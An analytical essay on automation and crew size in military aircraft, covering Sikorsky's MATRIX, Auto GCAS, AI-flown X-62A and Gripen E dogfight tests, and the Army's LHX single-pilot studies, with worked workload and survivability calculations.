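Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) lists lower pilot workload as a benefit of MATRIX, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since holding a hover in wind takes a lot of attention. But even if it is true for two pilots, it may not help one pilot who has to do both jobs. Here are some invented workload scores:

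| Crew | MATRIX | Workload of the busiest pilot | Mission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | Off | 60 | 4 |
| Two pilots | On | 45 | 3 |
| One pilot | On | 65 | 6 |

In this example, MATRIX reduces workload by 15 points, but the single pilot is still busier and makes more mistakes than the original crew. Comparing the first two rows tests the software, but only comparing the first and third tests whether it can replace a pilot. No published account of ALIAS compares crews in this way or reports NASA-TLX scores or crew errors.

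Comparing the H-60Mx with an ordinary Black Hawk would not show how much MATRIX contributed, because the H-60Mx also has new fly-by-wire controls, which the Army credits with making it more stable and easier to handle. Berger, Mansur and colleagues studied flight controls separately in a NASA simulator, using two scout missions to measure how workload and mission effectiveness differed between controls like those of the current fleet and advanced fly-by-wire. Their experiment shows that the Army can measure this kind of difference, although it did not involve MATRIX.

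The H-60Mx could provide the missing comparison by flying the same missions with two pilots and MATRIX off, two pilots and MATRIX on, and one pilot and MATRIX on. In the one-pilot flights, a safety pilot would step in only to prevent an accident. The missions should include a change of orders, a system failure and heavy radio traffic, because a second pilot is most valuable when several things go wrong at once. DARPA expects the Army to explore reduced-crew flight with the helicopter, but neither organisation has announced a comparison with a full crew.

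## Fighters in which software takes the controls

Unlike Sikorsky's MATRIX, which nearly always starts flying on a person's command, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls on its own. It has pulled American F-16s out of dives since 2014 and keeps control only long enough to stop the aircraft hitting the ground. In two other projects, software flew entire mock fights with a pilot aboard. DARPA tested software that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights, and Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter.

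### When Auto GCAS pulls up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). It works roughly like this:

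1. The software compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a terrain map stored on board.
2. Using the aircraft's known performance, it works out whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground.
3. While there is room to spare, it does nothing.
4. At the last instant, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it gives control back.

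The height of the "last instant" varies greatly from dive to dive. In a 5g pull, the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight, and gravity cancels about 1g of it. The remaining 4g bends the path into part of a circle with a radius of v² ÷ 4g, or about 5,100 feet at 480 knots. The height lost in the pull is this radius times (1 − the cosine of the dive angle). The table assumes flat ground, constant speed and one second to roll level.

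| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull | Lowest height to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 70 feet | 20 feet | 90 feet |
| 30° | 410 feet | 680 feet | 1,090 feet |
| 60° | 700 feet | 2,550 feet | 3,250 feet |

A real system also needs a safety margin. Even with that margin, the jet in the earlier example, at 500 feet with its nose five degrees low, would have more than five of its seven seconds before the software had to act. In a steep dive, the software can have to act while the jet is still thousands of feet up. Popular Science describes two cases from 2020 in which the pilots had lost consciousness and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet.

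### Why it waits so long

Air Combat Command, which oversees most of the US Air Force's fighters, says that Auto GCAS should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise happen. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would ruin attacks. Pilots would soon want to switch it off, and it can't prevent crashes when it's off.

Suppose a pilot attacks a ground target in a 30-degree dive at 480 knots and plans to pull out at 1,500 feet. On the figures above, Auto GCAS would not take control until about 1,090 feet, so it would not interfere. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound about 800 feet higher, at 1,900 feet, so it would go off on every normal attack. An automatic system can act later than a warning because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, and it also works when the pilot is unconscious.

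Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's first save, in 2014, came during this kind of attack. The aircraft recovered a split second before it would have hit the ground.

Waiting until only an immediate 5g pull can prevent a crash also removes the need to infer the pilot's intentions. At 1,900 feet the pilot may be attacking or may have passed out, and the software would need something like the plan-goal graph of Pilot's Associate to tell which. At the last moment it can pull up in either case, because the pilot would not want to hit the ground.

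The drawback is a small margin for error, which a mistake in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position could use up. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

### The override and the saves

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, though many of the pilots who need it are unable to. According to Mönch, the F-35 version first prompts the pilot to act and takes temporary control only if the pilot does not respond.

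Taking back control is fairly simple because the pilot receives an aircraft that is upright and climbing. Pilots don't always wait for the manoeuvre to end. In both of the 2020 cases, they regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. An Arizona student pilot who had blacked out did the same, pulling harder than the software had. For a moment, the pilot and the software were both flying the aircraft, but their inputs had the same aim, unlike those of the crew and autopilot at Nagoya.

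AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but Lockheed's probably just includes one more recent save, since AFRL earlier reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, though I would treat that figure as less certain than the official ones.

These are strong results for flight software, especially where the pilot was unconscious. A conscious pilot might sometimes have recovered without the system by pulling harder than 5g, which an F-16 can do. Both counts measure how often the system helped, but neither comes with the number of needless activations.

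The system is still spreading to other aircraft. According to AFRL, it moved to the F-35 in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026), an Air Force photo caption, describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

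Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre and a fixed rule for using it. DARPA set up the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to find out whether software that had learned to fight in simulation could safely fly a real fighter. The programme began with the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s in dogfights. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* says software went from there to controlling an actual F-16 in less than three years.

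The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other types. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

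The safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently of it, and they never had to do so in the dogfights. That is reassuring, but 21 flights is a small number. If the pilots had needed to disengage the AI on one flight in eight, on average, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance of no disengagements in 21 flights. The team also kept changing the agents, so the flights were not repeated tests of one system.

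The switch may not have been much protection at the closest moments either. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in little more than a second. McDaniel thought a fighter pilot who was watching continuously needed about that long to step in. The limits built into the aircraft therefore mattered as much as the pilots. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that these limits let the X-62A fly immature software without really putting the crew at risk. He also warns that a learned program may respond differently when given the same task twice.

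ACE was supposed to study pilots' trust as well as the agents' flying. DARPA did some of the trust research separately, in an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded the pilot's bodily responses. Such signals are hard to interpret, since a relaxed pilot may trust the software or may have stopped paying attention. The accounts of the X-62A dogfights give no measurements of trust. The nearest thing is a remark by Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE and told Aerospace America that the ride "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student, whose thoughts an instructor can't always guess.

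The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won, but a win rate would be little help in deciding how to divide work in a cockpit. The agent flew the fight while the people aboard supervised it. The experiment did not require them to answer a radio or manage a wider battle at the same time, and nobody compared their workload or awareness with that of a crew flying by hand.

Later X-62A flights used real sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the agent used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and fly into position against it. These flights were a harder technical test, but they still didn't examine how a pilot would share the job with the agent.

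### Centaur in the Gripen E

The Gripen E flights came closer to sharing tasks between pilot and software, because the pilot still had some to do. Under Project Beyond, funded by the Swedish government, Saab installed Helsing's Centaur agent in the fighter's ordinary avionics. The agent first flew in the aircraft on 28 May 2025. On 3 June it faced a real, crewed Gripen D in mock combat beyond visual range, a type of fighting that relies on radar and long-range missiles.

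Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, lists what Centaur can take in: the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and orders from commanders. It can steer the aircraft, engage targets and communicate with other aircraft. In the June flight the work was divided more cautiously:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Tracking the target | The aircraft's sensors, which supplied Centaur |
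| Manoeuvring for position | Centaur |
| Choosing the moment to fire | Centaur, which cued the pilot |
| Firing the simulated missile | The pilot |
| Commanding the aircraft | The pilot |

Saab's announcement says Centaur "cued the pilot to fire" (Saab, 2025), which supports the row on firing. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* instead says that the agent issued fire commands. The two descriptions may refer to the same cue, but they suggest different amounts of authority. If a pilot fires whenever the software gives the cue, the software is making most of the decision, even though the pilot still pulls the trigger.

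Accounts of the flying differ too. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands. Saab says the aircraft gave control to Centaur, and its version is more likely to be right because Saab was there.

Defence Industry Europe adds that a safety pilot was aboard to assume control if needed. The Gripen E has one seat, so the safety pilot must also have commanded the aircraft and responded to the firing cues. The announcements do not say whether that pilot would have taken over by moving the stick, as in Sikorsky's S-76, or by pressing a switch. Saab keeps mission software separate from the flight control system, which should make it easier to remove a faulty agent without losing control of the aircraft.

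Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told The War Zone (*Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025) that an AI agent like the one tested in the Gripen gives the pilot "a lot of free brain power" to do other things. This is the main argument for sharing tasks, and it is plausible, but a pilot who has to be ready to take over can't put all of that attention elsewhere. Saab published no workload measurements that would show how much attention was freed.

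The company did test the agent's fighting. It varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data from commanders. In *AI on wings*, slides by Saab's Peter Nilsson (2025) give the result as "50/50…in May", but not the number of fights.

Saab has since flown its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) says the company had been testing them in the Gripen E for around two years by November 2026, while *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates the flights from 2025. The agents' tasks have included assessing bomb damage and controlling an area. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that one agent also flew the aircraft in long-range combat. Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for deployment and that the Swedish air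 force might adopt them within months or a few years. Saab is also developing language models to help agent and pilot communicate, which addresses the coordination problem more directly than better manoeuvring would.

In the United States, the Air Force is converting more F-16s for autonomy tests under a project called VENOM.

### Three ways of passing control

| | Auto GCAS | X-62A dogfights | Centaur flights |
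|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the software | One recovery manoeuvre | Flying a close fight | Manoeuvring in a long-range fight |
| Trigger | A predicted collision | A planned test | A planned test |
| Time to arrange the handover | Seconds or less | Ample, before the fight | Ample, before the fight |
| Who can start it | The software | The crew | Apparently the pilot |
| How control returns | Automatically, or by pilot override | The crew disengages the agent | The pilot can take over |

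Only Auto GCAS is adaptive in the sense that it changes its own share of the work in flight. It uses a critical-event trigger of the kind the US Navy studied, and the short time available justifies giving it authority, as it does for a computer that brakes near V1. The other two are closer to adaptable automation, although the agents make far more decisions once they have control.

Rare takeovers with a narrow purpose are also easier for pilots to handle. Suppose a system moved tasks between pilot and software ten times an hour. A pilot who flew 200 hours a year and lost track of who was doing what after 1 per cent of the changes would be confused 20 times a year. Most F-16 pilots will never need Auto GCAS to save them, and if it does act, its 5g pull is hard to miss. Pilots stay in practice because they fly the aircraft the rest of the time, but they might still take more risks knowing the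 system is there.

Investigators can also tell more easily whether software was right to take the controls, because they can compare the aircraft's path with the ground and work out what would have happened if it hadn't. When software takes over the radio from a busy pilot, nobody can see the mistake the pilot would otherwise have made, so the benefit shows up only in a comparison over many flights.

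Missile evasion is harder to automate. In late 2025, in a project called Have Remy, the X-62A's software responded to a simulated missile warning by evading without any action from the pilot (Defense One, 2026). Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the idea to Auto GCAS. The time pressure is similar, but a missile warning can be false, whereas the ground is where the map shows it, within some margin of error. There are also several ways to evade a missile, and some may turn the aircraft towards another threat or away from a wingman who needs help. A pilot may have good reason to hold course for two more seconds. Letting pilots authorise automatic evasion before a mission, as the Cognitive Cockpit did for defensive tasks, would work better here than simply copying Auto GCAS.

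## One seat or two: automation in place of a crew member

Software has flown fighters, including the X-62A and the Gripen E, so one person might be able to do a job that used to take two. The US Army had a similar hope in the 1980s, when it wanted a single pilot for the scout and attack version of its Light Helicopter Family (LHX). It compared one- and two-person crews before giving up the idea.

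The LHX pilot's job would be hard. *Army Pilot Ergonomics* (Stevens and Statler, 1982) describes a few minutes of a hypothetical mission in which the pilot contacts friendly troops, finds the enemy, passes targets to attack helicopters, helps them choose firing positions and evades a threat, all while flying close to the ground, possibly at night and under fire.

Key and Aiken (1984), in *Aircrew-Aircraft Integration*, divide the work of a two-person helicopter crew into controlling the flight path, which is the pilot's main job, and managing the mission, which is mostly the copilot's. A lone LHX pilot would have had to do both. They warn that research on helicopter flight control had almost always assumed a copilot, so designers had little evidence about single-pilot operation.

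### What a second person adds

A second crew member shares the workload and checks the pilot's work. If a pilot enters the wrong altitude once in every 100 attempts and a partner notices four out of five of these mistakes, a wrong altitude gets through only once in 500 attempts. The check helps less when both people rely on the same bad information, as the Black Hawk crew near Washington did when radio interference removed a word from the controller's message.

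Two crew members can also look in different directions at once. *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985), an Army study of the LHX cockpit, describes a common enemy trick from earlier wars. One gun fired to hold the pilot's attention while another, which a second crew member might have spotted, shot the aircraft down.

Judgement is harder to measure. New Army pilots left training about 75 per cent ready for operations and learned the rest by flying with someone experienced. A single-seat helicopter would have ended that apprenticeship. The Army would also have needed a two-seat trainer, because the simulators of the time could not adequately teach some of the most dangerous skills, such as attacking a target while flying just above the ground.

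In a two-seat aircraft, if one crew member is wounded or passes out, the other may be able to fly home. This requires a second set of controls and someone trained to land with them. In modelling for the Army study, the two-seat LHX was about 25 per cent more survivable because of this redundancy.

Hickman and colleagues looked for further evidence in the Navy's accident records:

| Two-seat aircraft | Accident rate | Single-seat aircraft | Accident rate |
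|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 2.77 | F-8 | 4.79 |
| A-6 | 1.52 | A-7 | 2.66 |

In both pairs, the single-seat aircraft had about 1.7 times as many accidents for the same amount of flying. But the aircraft also differed in design, age and missions, and Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a simple comparison. They also report 41 accidents from pilot error in the A-7 and five in the A-6. Those are raw counts, so part of the gap may exist because the Navy flew one type more than the other.

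### What a single seat saves

Leaving out the second seat would have made the LHX 600 to 750 pounds lighter, or about 15 per cent lighter by another estimate in the same Army study. A lighter helicopter is usually cheaper to build and more agile. But a lone pilot needs more automation, which costs money to develop and test, so the single-seat version would have been only somewhat cheaper, according to the study.

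Estimates of the running costs varied widely. *Weapon Systems* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, compares figures from two of the competing contractors. One estimated that the single-pilot cockpit would provide 10 per cent of the savings the Army expected from the LHX. The other estimated that it would cut total operating and support costs by about a quarter.

With one pilot in each LHX, the Army could fly more missions with the pilots it had. It did not expect to employ fewer pilots overall, because demand for helicopters was growing. The benefit depended on finding people who could do the job alone. Hickman and colleagues worried that the single-seat LHX would need exceptionally able pilots, whom other branches of the Army would also want.

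A lone pilot also doesn't have to spend time talking to a partner. The LHX was supposed to be exposed to the enemy for only 10 seconds at a time, compared with 30 for the Apache. It would rise from cover, search for targets with its sensors, drop down while the pilot chose one, and rise again to fire. According to GAO, the Army thought 10 seconds might be too short for two people to coordinate.

### Counting the overloads

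The Army study made its main comparison with a computer model of workload. Analysts reviewed 24 missions and picked out 29 segments, such as reconnaissance or an attack on a ground target. They broke each segment into small actions and estimated how long each action took and how much seeing, hearing, thinking and movement it required. The model added up the demands of simultaneous actions and identified the segments in which a crew member had too much to do.

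| Segments with an overload, out of 29 | One crew member | Two crew members |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 29 | 15 |
| Full automation | 2 | 0 |

These results are usually taken to show that the LHX needed two people, but they also strongly support automation. One pilot with full automation was overloaded in two segments, while two people without it were overloaded in 15, so by this measure the automation helped more than the second person.

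However, the pilot was still overloaded in the two remaining segments, which were central to the mission. One was reconnaissance, the main purpose of a scout. The study's main text describes the other as an attack on a ground target, but its summary describes it as air-to-air combat.

The analysts also assumed that the automation would work, although much of it did not yet exist. When they checked the Army's draft requirements, they found that these left out several of the automatic functions in the model, and they expected more overloads as a result. Because the demands of each action were estimates, the table is better evidence of the relative size of the problem than of exactly where a real pilot would fail.

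### One pilot in a virtual cockpit

The study also included a simulation at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Four pilots, each flying alone, wore helmets that displayed a computer-generated cockpit and landscape. They flew towards enemy tanks against opposition from a helicopter, an anti-aircraft gun and three missile sites.

On a scale from 1 to 7, pilots rated their chances of survival at 1.5 with a 40-degree view in one eye and at 5.75 with a 120-degree view in both. Better displays can therefore provide some of what a second crew member's eyes would.

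Other problems came from having one person do two things at once. Other threats often destroyed the aircraft while the pilot was guiding a missile to a tank. Hickman and colleagues suggested a missile that guides itself after launch, which would remove the task instead of giving it to a copilot or a computer. Pilots could also select and fire weapons by voice, but when a weapon failed to fire, as sometimes happened, the pilot's stress rose immediately. A copilot could have dealt with the fault while the pilot kept flying.

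No two-person crew flew in this simulation, so it identified the lone pilot's difficulties without measuring how much a partner would have helped.

### Adding the copilot's job to the pilot's

*Advanced Helicopter Cockpit and Control Configurations for Helicopter Combat Missions* (Haworth, Atencio and colleagues, 1987) compared the two arrangements directly in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. Army test pilots flew a 20-minute mission in a motion simulator, with visibility of 2 kilometres and cloud at 200 feet. They flew low between waypoints, attacked a ground target, hovered to send a report and fought an enemy helicopter.

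In the two-person condition, the pilot only flew, while an experienced Army aviator in the control room handled the copilot's duties, such as navigation and choosing where to attack from. In the one-person condition, the pilot did everything. The researchers tried many versions of the flight controls, some of which could hold height, heading, speed or position automatically.

Pilots rated how easily they could fly the helicopter on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A rating better than 3.5 counts as satisfactory.

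| Part of the mission | Effect of flying alone on the average rating |
|---|---|
| Low-level flight | 2.2 points worse |
| Attack on a ground target | Slightly more than half a point worse |
| Air-to-air combat | Slightly worse |

The difference between flying with one pilot and with two was largest in low-level flight, where the lone pilot had to navigate and communicate while avoiding the ground. All ten versions of the more automated control system were satisfactory with a copilot, but only one was satisfactory without a copilot. That version could hold altitude, heading, speed and position. Automatic altitude hold was especially useful because it freed the pilot's left hand for other tasks.

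The copilot made little difference in combat. Air-to-air fights usually lasted less than 20 seconds once the pilot could see the enemy, so the copilot hardly had time to say anything useful, and pilots ignored everything else until the fight was over. Haworth and colleagues suggest that spoken instructions may even have hindered pilots in the ground attack, where the displays already guided them to the target.

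On two workload questionnaires, pilots reported higher workload when flying alone than with a copilot. Their workload also varied significantly between parts of the mission when they flew alone, but not when they had a copilot, which suggests that the second person helped most by reducing the pilot's work at the busiest moments. An average over the whole flight would have hidden much of that benefit.

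In the hover task, the lone pilot had to type a report while keeping the helicopter still in wind and turbulence. Key and Aiken describe an earlier Sikorsky experiment in which typing with one hand disrupted flying with the other, and vice versa. In the NASA simulator, a lone pilot could do both satisfactorily if the controls held the helicopter's position automatically. However, the simulated position hold was probably more accurate than any real one at the time.

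The comparison has an important weakness because pilots with a copilot rated only the flying, and nobody measured how hard the copilot was working. The 2.2-point difference therefore shows how much workload the copilot's job added to the pilot's, but not how much better a two-person crew would have done the mission as a whole. The pilots with a copilot also gave their low-level ratings on a familiar part of the course, which may have made their flying seem easier.

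### The return to two seats

Hickman and colleagues recommended a two-seat design until simulations had shown that one pilot was enough. One reason was that the Army would have to stop the programme for a redesign if a single-seat helicopter failed, whereas a two-seat helicopter that turned out to need only one pilot could carry fuel or weapons in the empty space.

The Army was slow to give up the single-seat LHX. In 1986 it was willing to consider giving the most demanding missions to the Apache so that one pilot could manage the rest. The single-seat design would then have depended partly on the LHX flying easier missions. *Weapons Systems*, a GAO report from March 1987, says the Army was still unsure whether one pilot could fly the aircraft and operate its targeting systems, and had added a two-seat attack version to the development programme.

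According to GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992), preliminary research in 1987 showed that the mission of the LHX, which eventually became the Comanche, was too much work for one person. The Army chose a crew of two, a pilot and a copilot who also operated the weapons.

The second seat added weight and cost, but most of the programme's later financial trouble had other causes. The estimated price of each helicopter rose by more than 40 per cent after 1988, by which time the Army had already dropped the single-seat design. Over the same period, the Army cut its planned purchase from 2,096 helicopters to 1,292, which spread the development costs over fewer aircraft.

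Mislick (1988), in *A Comparative Analysis of Tilt Rotor Aircraft Versus Helicopters Using Simulator Results*, also concluded that a two-person cockpit was notably safer and produced fewer overloads. However, the simulators had only one pilot, so the study could not directly compare one- and two-person crews, which limits the support it adds for a second crew member.

The second seat later offered a benefit that the Army's crew-size studies had not examined. *RAH 66 Comanche Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2002), a paper from the Army's professional association, AUSA, proposed that Comanche crews direct drones from the cockpit to see what lay ahead. Hickman and colleagues had predicted more generally that air forces would keep adding equipment and missions to an aircraft after it entered service, and that a lone pilot who was already fully occupied could not take on more.

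### Fighters with an optional or extra person

Some of today's fighters have one seat and others have two. The F-15EX, the newest American F-15, has two, but a single pilot can fly it and operate its weapons. The US Air Force bought it largely to replace the single-seat F-15C, whose squadrons had pilots but no weapon systems officers. The second seat may therefore be empty on a mission, but it lets the Air Force choose between one and two crew members, much as Hickman and colleagues wanted for the LHX.

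China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S, and many analysts infer that the second crew member will direct drones or manage the wider battle. The inference is reasonable, partly because China had already trained J-20 pilots for several years without a two-seat version, which suggests that training is not the main purpose of the second seat. Chinese state media have also promoted the idea of working with drones. But China has published no trials comparing the J-20S with the single-seat J-20, so the aircraft is evidence of what Chinese planners may want, not of whether a second crew member improves results. South Korea's aircraft industry has proposed a similar role for the two-seat version of its KF-21 fighter.

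The United States is also preparing single-seat fighters to direct drones. The F-35 has no two-seat version. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 drone in flight, according to the drone's maker, General Atomics. The demonstration did not establish how many drones a lone pilot could direct during a fight.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pilot directs four drones and each needs a ten-second decision every two minutes. The drones then take up a third of the pilot's time. If their requests are evenly spaced, one arrives every 30 seconds, so there is a two-in-three chance that one will interrupt a 20-second dogfight. The pilots in the NASA simulator ignored all their other tasks in such fights, and a pilot with drones would probably ignore the drones.

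A second crew member could answer the drones' requests, or the drones could carry on by themselves until the pilot was free. The second option gives the drones more authority but may remove the need for another seat. The decision about crew size therefore depends partly on how much independence a country allows its drones. Brand and Schulte's associate system helped helicopter crews who directed three drones, but those crews had two people.

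### One pilot in a tanker or an airliner

In October 2022, the US Air Force flew a KC-46 tanker on two sorties with one pilot, instead of the usual two, and one refuelling boom operator. The longer sortie included refuelling. An instructor pilot was also aboard as a safety observer, so the flights did not test what would happen if the only pilot became incapacitated.

The Air Force said the flights were preparation for emergencies in which it might have to operate with a reduced crew. Outside commentators connected them with a possible war in the Pacific, where tankers would be in great demand and bases might come under attack. Either reason could justify accepting more risk for a short time, but not removing the second pilot from routine flights. Two successful sorties are far too few to estimate how much riskier a single-pilot tanker would be.

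The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a civil regulator, commissioned a study of airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. One proposal would let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone, and a longer-term proposal would have only one pilot aboard. The study combined a hazard analysis with simulator experiments.

In 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it was not possible to show adequately that one pilot at the controls in the cruise was as safe as two. Its concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a resting pilot who has to wake up and help in an emergency. EASA did not find that the idea was dangerous, but in airline safety the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove the pilot.

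Much of this applies to military tankers and transports, which fly long distances and often have several people aboard. A KC-46 pilot, like an airline pilot, can fall ill or misread an instrument. The concern about waking a resting colleague applies only when the aircraft carries a second pilot.

The finding is less relevant to fighters. Air forces have long accepted fighters with a single pilot, who can usually eject and has no passengers to protect. They can also accept more risk when the mission is important enough, whereas an airline has to match the safety of its existing flights.

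### Can automation replace the second person?

The argument for removing a crew member usually depends on five claims:

1. The second person is there to do certain tasks.
2. Software can do those tasks well enough.
3. The remaining pilot will then have a manageable workload.
4. The arrangement will still work when equipment fails or the pilot is incapacitated.
5. The savings are worth whatever the crew loses.

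The opening claim leaves out checking and shared judgement. Checking is a task too, however, and automation can take over part of it, perhaps doing that part better than a copilot. The German assistants CASSY and CAMA compared the pilot's actions with the flight plan, and Auto GCAS catches one deadly mistake very reliably. Software also doesn't become absorbed in the same target as the pilot. But it checks only for what its designers anticipated, while a copilot may question a plan simply because it seems unwise.

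Confidence in the software is much easier to justify now than in 1985. Hickman and colleagues listed what a lone LHX pilot would need, including automatic navigation, target recognition, terrain avoidance and wide helmet displays. The contractors' plans for such a cockpit amounted to a high-risk programme. Automatic navigation and helmet displays are now ordinary equipment, a Black Hawk has flown with nobody aboard, and AI agents flew a Gripen in mock long-range combat in 2025. But these successes were separate, and a lone pilot would need the software to navigate, watch for threats and handle changes of plan on the same mission, against an enemy trying to deceive it.

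Even good software leaves the pilot with more to supervise. Stevens and Statler counted 40 display formats and more than 675 abbreviations in the F-18's cockpit, which was among the most advanced of its day. Fighter pilots later told Hickman's team that it was almost impossible to stay proficient in everything their aircraft could do. F-15 pilots usually mastered only three or four of the radar's many modes. They managed alone partly by leaving some of the radar's abilities unused, and a workload questionnaire would not measure that lost capability.

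The best way to address this worry is to automate whole jobs, so that the pilot gives one instruction instead of operating several systems. Sikorsky's MATRIX does this for flying, but nobody has yet shown that a lone pilot using it can match a full crew.

Automation failures are difficult for a lone pilot because they take away help just when it is needed. Hickman and colleagues expected that a lone pilot would have to abandon a mission after less equipment damage than a two-person crew would. Backup computers can make such failures rarer, but they won't help if they all contain the same faulty software. Automation is more promising when the pilot is incapacitated. The Army has tested a Black Hawk that can return to base if the pilot's vital signs show a serious problem, and software that can land safely may be more useful than a crew member who has never been trained to land.

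Whether the savings are worth it depends on what an air force counts. Hickman and colleagues argued that if adding a crew member to each of five helicopters saved one aircraft, that would pay for all five extra people. A rough calculation supports them on the cost of aircraft but also shows that they left something out. Suppose a two-seat helicopter costs 10 per cent more than a single-seater, so the same money buys either 91 two-seaters or 100 single-seaters, and that each mission loses 3 per cent of the two-seaters or 4 per cent of the single-seaters.

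| After ten missions | Single-seat | Two-seat |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters at the start | 100 | 91 |
| Helicopters left | 66 | 67 |
| Helicopters lost | 34 | 24 |
| Crew members aboard those lost | 34 | 48 |

The two-seat force starts smaller but catches up after about ten missions. However, it needs nearly twice as many crew members, and more of them are aboard helicopters that are lost. It would put fewer people at risk than the single-seat force only if the second crew member cut the loss rate by roughly half, about twice the improvement assumed here.
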